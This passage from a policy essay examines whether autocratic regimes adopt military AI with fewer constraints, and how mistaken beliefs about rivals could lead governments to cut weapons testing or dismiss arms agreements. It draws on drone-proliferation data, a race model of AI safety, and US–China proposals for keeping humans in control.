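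Democracies therefore do cheat on arms agreements, sometimes for years. None of these breaches was as large as the Soviet one, and a newspaper or legislature helped expose the American and German ones. The comparison is biased, since nobody can count the violations that stayed secret. With that reservation, the record supports the narrow claim that autocracies can break agreements on a larger scale and hide it for longer, especially under treaties that nobody can verify.

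### How far drones and germs can stand in for AI

Armed drones are a good comparison for military AI that comes as a finished product. A government can acquire its first armed drones by signing one contract, and the same is true of a loitering munition with target-recognition software. Aircraft carriers are a better comparison for software that has to link an entire force, because buying a carrier is easier than learning to operate it.

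The drone studies also describe a market in which a few exporters decided who could buy, which may not be true of AI. Any government can download the many Chinese language models whose weights are public. If China, Turkey and the United States set different conditions for selling autonomous drones, non-democracies could gain an advantage in finished weapons like the one they had after 2010, but they are unlikely to gain one in language models.

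Drones are easier to see than AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that human pilots fly most of the drones in Ukraine and that outsiders can detect their manufacture and deployment. Governments have still failed to control them. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million in 2024, and forecasters expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. The paper predicts that autonomous drones will be harder to govern than piloted ones, and that AI in logistics, cyber operations and command systems will be harder still. AI will also be harder to count, so future studies of its spread will probably have worse data than the drone studies had.

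The Soviet biological weapons programme is weak evidence of how quickly an army will deploy something it wants to use every day, because biological weapons work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The programme is more useful for understanding secrecy. A weapons programme disguised as vaccine research resembles AI work in a civilian laboratory, since both can move from permitted to forbidden purposes with little outward change. Autonomy may be even easier to hide, because a software update can give drones the ability to choose targets after an inspector has counted them and left.

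However, military AI is easier to discover when it is used in war. The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons in laboratories and storage, but Russia's autonomous drones crash in Ukraine, where investigators have read the code on at least one of them. A country at peace could hide a banned weapons programme for years, but one that uses its weapons in large numbers probably could not hide it for long.

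### Evidence that could change the answer

The most useful new study would extend the drone dataset beyond 2019. Turkey now sells armed drones more widely than China does, and Washington has loosened its export rules. If the gap between democracies and non-democracies shrinks as buyers gain more sellers to choose from, supply explains the gap. If non-democracies remain several times as likely to buy from every seller, their domestic politics must matter more than Horowitz and colleagues thought.

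Researchers could build a dataset on military AI like the one on drones. For each country and year, they would record whether units use a few specific systems, such as munitions that choose their own targets or software that proposes targets to commanders. They would need to separate personalist regimes from party dictatorships to see whether the nuclear pattern also holds for AI. They would also need to date regular use separately from the first purchase.

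Researchers could sort the known breaches of arms agreements by regime type and by whether inspectors had access. If autocracies cheat more often even under inspection, the Soviet case reflects the nature of the regime. If the difference mostly disappears under inspection, the lack of verification explains much of the Soviet case.

Russia could supply some of the missing evidence by letting foreign inspectors into its military's main biological laboratories, including the one in Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk). The military has never allowed this. Access would show whether the programme ended with the Soviet Union or outlasted the press freedom and competitive elections that Russia had in the 1990s.

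## How a mistaken belief would distort AI safety policy

Soviet biologists justified making germ weapons partly by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. A government that makes the same mistake about military AI, by assuming that autocratic rivals face no constraints, may test its own systems less and stop seeking agreements. If it instead overrates those constraints, it may rely on promises that its rivals are not keeping.

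### How the belief enters policy

In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told American commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend.) He also told them to judge risks "as if we were at war". His reason was that military AI is a race, and "speed wins". The memorandum's public text names no rival country and does not mention any rival's system of government, so the argument would be the same if China were a democracy. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung object that Hegseth measures success by how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not by how reliable it is.

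The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on the subject, did link a rival's restraint to the kind of state it is. Its vice-chairman, Robert Work, had put forward the hypothesis about authoritarian regimes in 2015. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, judged that American procedures could keep autonomous weapons safe and lawful, but saw "little evidence" that competitors had anything as rigorous. It said that Russia and China had published nothing like Directive 3000.09 and that their procedures were "secret, if they exist at all". It concluded that promises from either country on autonomous weapons "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly burden states that obey international law, among them the United States and "its democratic allies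 and partners".

The commissioners had little evidence for inferring bad faith from secrecy. They noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria and that a Chinese company advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as able to make autonomous strikes, but the advertisement is only a marketing claim. They also gave two reasons for opposing a ban that would hold even if the belief about autocracies were wrong. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and nobody could verify compliance unless foreign inspectors could read a weapon's code at short notice.

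Looser versions of the commission's argument are common in 2026. Palantir's manifesto warned of adversaries who will not pause for debate, and President Trump has said that broad restraints could hand China an advantage, according to Baptista and Chen's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### A decision that depends on one probability

Suppose a defence ministry can field a weapon sooner by cutting its tests, but doing so adds 2 units of expected harm from accidents. Fielding early is worth 5 units if the rival is unconstrained and racing ahead, and nothing if the rival has constraints of its own. With these invented numbers, a ministry that wrongly believes its rival is unconstrained would cut the tests expecting to gain 3 units, and would instead be 2 units worse off.

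Let *p* be the probability that the rival is unconstrained. The expected result of cutting the tests is 5*p* − 2, so cutting them is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.4. An official who puts *p* at 0.3 expects to lose 0.5 and keeps the tests. If a persuasive briefing raises his estimate to 0.7, he expects to gain 1.5 and cuts them, even though the weapon, the tests and the accidents are the same.

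*p* is easy to overestimate, because the rival has to be faster as well as free of courts and voters. Suppose the official is 90 percent sure that China faces fewer accountability limits. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it faces fewer constraints in total, and if that is also true, a 60 percent chance that it adopts military AI faster. Multiplying the three gives about 0.32, which is below the threshold. If he uses only the first estimate, 0.9, he will cut the tests.

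The belief matters more for some systems than for others. If an accident would do ten times as much damage, as it might with software that warns of a nuclear attack, cutting the tests would never be worthwhile, even if the official were certain about the rival. For warehouse software, where an accident does almost no damage, the cut would be worthwhile at almost any value of *p*. A mistaken belief does the most harm for systems between these extremes, which probably include targeting tools and armed drones.

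### The race model

The worked decision treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a race each side responds to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model does not include regime type.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium,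 in which no team would do better by changing only its own safety level.

A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With two teams and *μ* set at 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% | 23% |

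More knowledge about capabilities makes this race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to stay in front, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it.

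There is an exception when enmity is low and skill counts for little. With enmity (*e*) at 0.25 and the importance of skill (*μ*) at 0.5, two teams face a 42 percent risk of disaster if each knows both teams' capabilities, compared with 73 percent if each knows only its own.

The teams in the model are never wrong about each other, but the leader's rule for choosing a safety level shows what a mistake would do. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead. It can choose a safety level of 0.8, accept a 20 percent risk of disaster and still win. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.2, it will accept an 80 percent risk, even though it could have won with a 20 percent risk.

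Military AI fits the model only loosely. Military competition has no finishing line, and a drone accident usually hurts the people near it, not both governments. The model fits nuclear warning systems and cyberattacks on command networks better, because one side's failure there could start a war.

The result about knowledge is also narrower than it may seem, because it concerns only knowledge of how capable each team is. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and making agreements that let teams escape the equilibrium. Such agreements would be hard to sustain if neither side knew anything about the other's precautions.

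### Less testing

A government can believe its rivals are careless and still test its own weapons carefully. The commission wanted the United States to keep up rigorous testing, and warned that competition might push states to field untested systems. Five years later, Hegseth listed testing among the "blockers" to remove. He treated tests mainly as a source of delay, but they also find faults that would otherwise remain in the weapons.

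Cutting tests can also change what the rival does. If a Chinese planner hears that the Pentagon is fielding AI with fewer checks, he has a new argument for doing the same. If his response raises the expected harm from accidents in the worked decision from 2 to 3, because two poorly tested systems now face each other, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An official who ignores that response will cut tests too readily.

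### Agreements dismissed in advance

China's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is some evidence against the commission's pessimism. In 2021 the commission noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that China would make such a pledge. It urged Washington to seek one anyway, and Xi made the pledge in November 2024. If the American government had assumed that Chinese promises were worthless, it might never have asked.

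The commission accepted that nobody could verify the nuclear pledge, but still thought it could help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to build risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself. It did not extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons. One defence is that a ruler gives up almost nothing by making the nuclear pledge, while a ban on autonomous weapons would deprive him of something his army wants, so he would be more tempted to cheat. That is a good reason to expect cheating from elected governments as well as autocracies. India, for example, secretly kept chemical weapons after promising not to.

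A government that dismisses agreements in advance also loses a chance to learn about a rival's plans. A refusal or an unusual demand for a loophole would reveal something about them, as China's five conditions for banning a weapon did.

### Accidents peculiar to autocracies

Officials who imagine an autocracy as fast and unconstrained will prepare for a deliberate surprise attack. They are less likely to prepare for accidents caused by the constraints autocracies do have, such as errors by planning software trained on officers' false reports.

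A slow reply in a crisis is another example. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. The two governments would have only minutes to talk, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

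An American commander who believes that Chinese officers can act as they please may interpret an unanswered call as a hostile decision. If Freeman is right, the Chinese officer may simply lack permission to answer.

### The missile gap and its Chinese counterpart

Americans have overestimated a secretive rival before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence forecast that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the government had allowed a "missile gap" to open. In February 1961, Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no such gap. In September, a new estimate that drew on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

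The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet secrecy had made the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead hard to correct, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged it by boasting about missile production. Many historians think the Soviet Union's real inferiority was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

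Chinese experts seem to have made a similar error about American AI. CSET researchers read 58 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2016 and 2020. The writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections, and they often cited the gap as a reason for China to invest more. They feared that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences or leave China less time to respond to an attack. CSET compared their concerns with the missile gap.

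CSET compared the Chinese estimates with public reporting, but secret American programmes may be more advanced than the public knows. The articles also predate the war with Iran, which gave Chinese officials better evidence. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in that war.

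Chinese officials may also come to see the United States as the less constrained power. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for human control over all relevant weapons when asked about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI. A Chinese reader of Hegseth's memorandum could conclude that Washington had dropped its safeguards and that it would be too risky for Beijing to keep its own.

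Beliefs about rivals influence voters as well as officials. In two survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. This suggests that a politician who exaggerates a rival's progress will find it easier to win support for a weapon. The experiments measured opinions about imagined situations, though, so they do not show that voters would press for fewer tests.

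### Trusting restraint that does not exist

The opposite mistake, believing that an unconstrained rival is constrained, can be just as serious. In the worked decision, a government loses 2 if it cuts its tests when its rival is constrained. It loses 3 if it keeps its tests when its rival is unconstrained, because it gives up an advantage worth 5 to avoid accidents worth 2.

The simplest way to make this mistake is to assume that a government does what it declares. Jiang Bin's statement sounds strict, but no Chinese court, newspaper or legislature can check whether the PLA complies. A Russian defence official made a similar promise in 2023, and about two years later Ukraine was recovering V2U drones that nobody could recall after launch. The official may have meant what he said, and the war may have changed the policy afterwards.

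Some people trust rulers' self-interest more than their words. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to give up important decisions. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System," only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a nuclear launch.

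That argument is persuasive about the launch order itself but less reassuring about the information the chairman would act on. Baptista and Chen cite Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. A ruler's wish to keep power for himself also doesn't protect civilians from a drone that picks its own target, since using such a drone doesn't reduce his power.

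A third mistake is to spend less on defences against a rival's AI because its military seems weak. Accounts of frightened Chinese officers and falsified maintenance records might lead policymakers to expect the PLA's AI to fail, but false reports do little damage to software that recognises ships or vehicles. Russia's weak command networks have not stopped it from launching thousands of drones with simple machine vision.

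Trust is most dangerous when a government signs an agreement that nobody can verify and then stops monitoring the other parties. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under such a treaty. The commission's warning about empty promises is strongest for agreements of this kind, because a state that kept an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons could discover during a war that its enemy had not.

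Outsiders can also place too much trust in a democracy. In 2021 the commissioners were confident in American autonomous weapons because of the Pentagon's testing and review. The Pentagon has since made deep cuts to its testing office, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive the review. An ally that still relied on the commission's judgment would be trusting much weaker procedures than the commission described.

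### When speed may be right anyway

Defenders of Hegseth's memorandum can reply that the rival's constraints are irrelevant. An army that learns to use AI first may deter or win a war even if its opponent is equally cautious and slow. Ukraine, for example, had reason to hurry whatever rules Russia followed.

To include this reply in the worked decision, suppose that fielding early is worth *g* even against a constrained rival. Cutting the tests is worthwhile if 5*p* + *g*(1 − *p*) is more than 2. If *g* is 1, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If *g* is more than 2, cutting the tests is worthwhile whatever the official believes about the rival, so a mistaken belief about autocracies would not change the decision.

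The case for speed therefore depends on the value of an early start, which military planners have often overestimated. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite a study by Congress's auditors of the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon and its contractors had claimed that a laser-guided weapon could destroy a target with a single bomb, but the auditors found that aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped analysts process targets far faster than American forces struck them.

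Even if speed is very valuable, the Pentagon can gain it without cutting tests. Most of the delays Steckler found in the United States came from contracts, factories, budgets and the services' habits. Hegseth's list of blockers includes slow contracting and obstacles to sharing data, and a military can remove many of those without making a weapon more likely to fail.

### Policies that work under either belief

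Because outsiders cannot settle how constrained China and Russia are, the most useful policies are those that make sense at both 0.3 and 0.7. Faster testing is one. Suppose the ministry could spend 0.5 on more testers, ranges and simulators, do all the same tests in less time, and so keep 3 of the 5 units that fielding early is worth. If fielding early is again worth nothing against a constrained rival, the expected results are:

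| Choice | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tests as they are | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the tests | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Pay for faster tests | +0.4 | +1.6 |

Paying for faster tests is the best choice at both values. Cutting tests is better only if *p* is above 0.75. These numbers are invented too. Some tests also cannot go faster, because a crew needs time to learn a system and testers may have to wait for bad weather.

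Limits on the most dangerous uses also make sense under either belief. In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a set of these in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial American and Chinese dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Their main proposals, as Baptista and Chen report them, are:

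- **Cyberattacks:** only a human may start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson).
- **Nuclear weapons:** AI may never decide to use them, or attack nuclear command systems by itself (Jiang).
- **Definitions:** both countries should agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they can't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy (Jiang).
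- **Incidents:** a military hotline would let one side say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation (Jiang).

If China is already restrained, it gives up little by agreeing to these limits, and both sides gain some predictability. If it isn't, the United States still loses little, because it has not given up any weapon it would want to use. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

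Official talks have moved in the same direction. After Xi's visit to the White House in September, the Chinese government's account included a statement that AI "must be kept under human control". The American government announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification. She considers them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control.

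Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day, but his wording varied (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version could forbid a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link, while the last would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Jiang's proposal for a shared definition addresses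 this problem.

A hotline would need to allow for the way the Chinese system works. The two governments could agree in advance on a few standard messages, such as one confirming that a system has malfunctioned, and authorise duty officers to send them without permission. This would help if Chinese officers are afraid to act alone, and do no harm otherwise. In 2021 the commission suggested a similar agreement on encounters between autonomous systems, based on the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships at sea.

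Research on verification is also worth funding under either belief, because it would replace guesses about the rival with evidence. The commission proposed that weapons keep tamper-proof records of what they do, which foreign inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. It also noted that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons. American officials could want Soviet warheads to be secure without trusting the Soviet leadership. The commission did not know whether there is an equivalent technology for AI that would make a system safer without also making it a better weapon.

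Some proposals do not pass this test yet. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. A country that kept to the moratorium could fall behind one that secretly broke it, so until someone finds a way to verify compliance, the moratorium's value depends heavily on what each side believes about the other. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed a less risky step, extending the American and Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and working out how to verify it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could begin by saying which military operations count as major.
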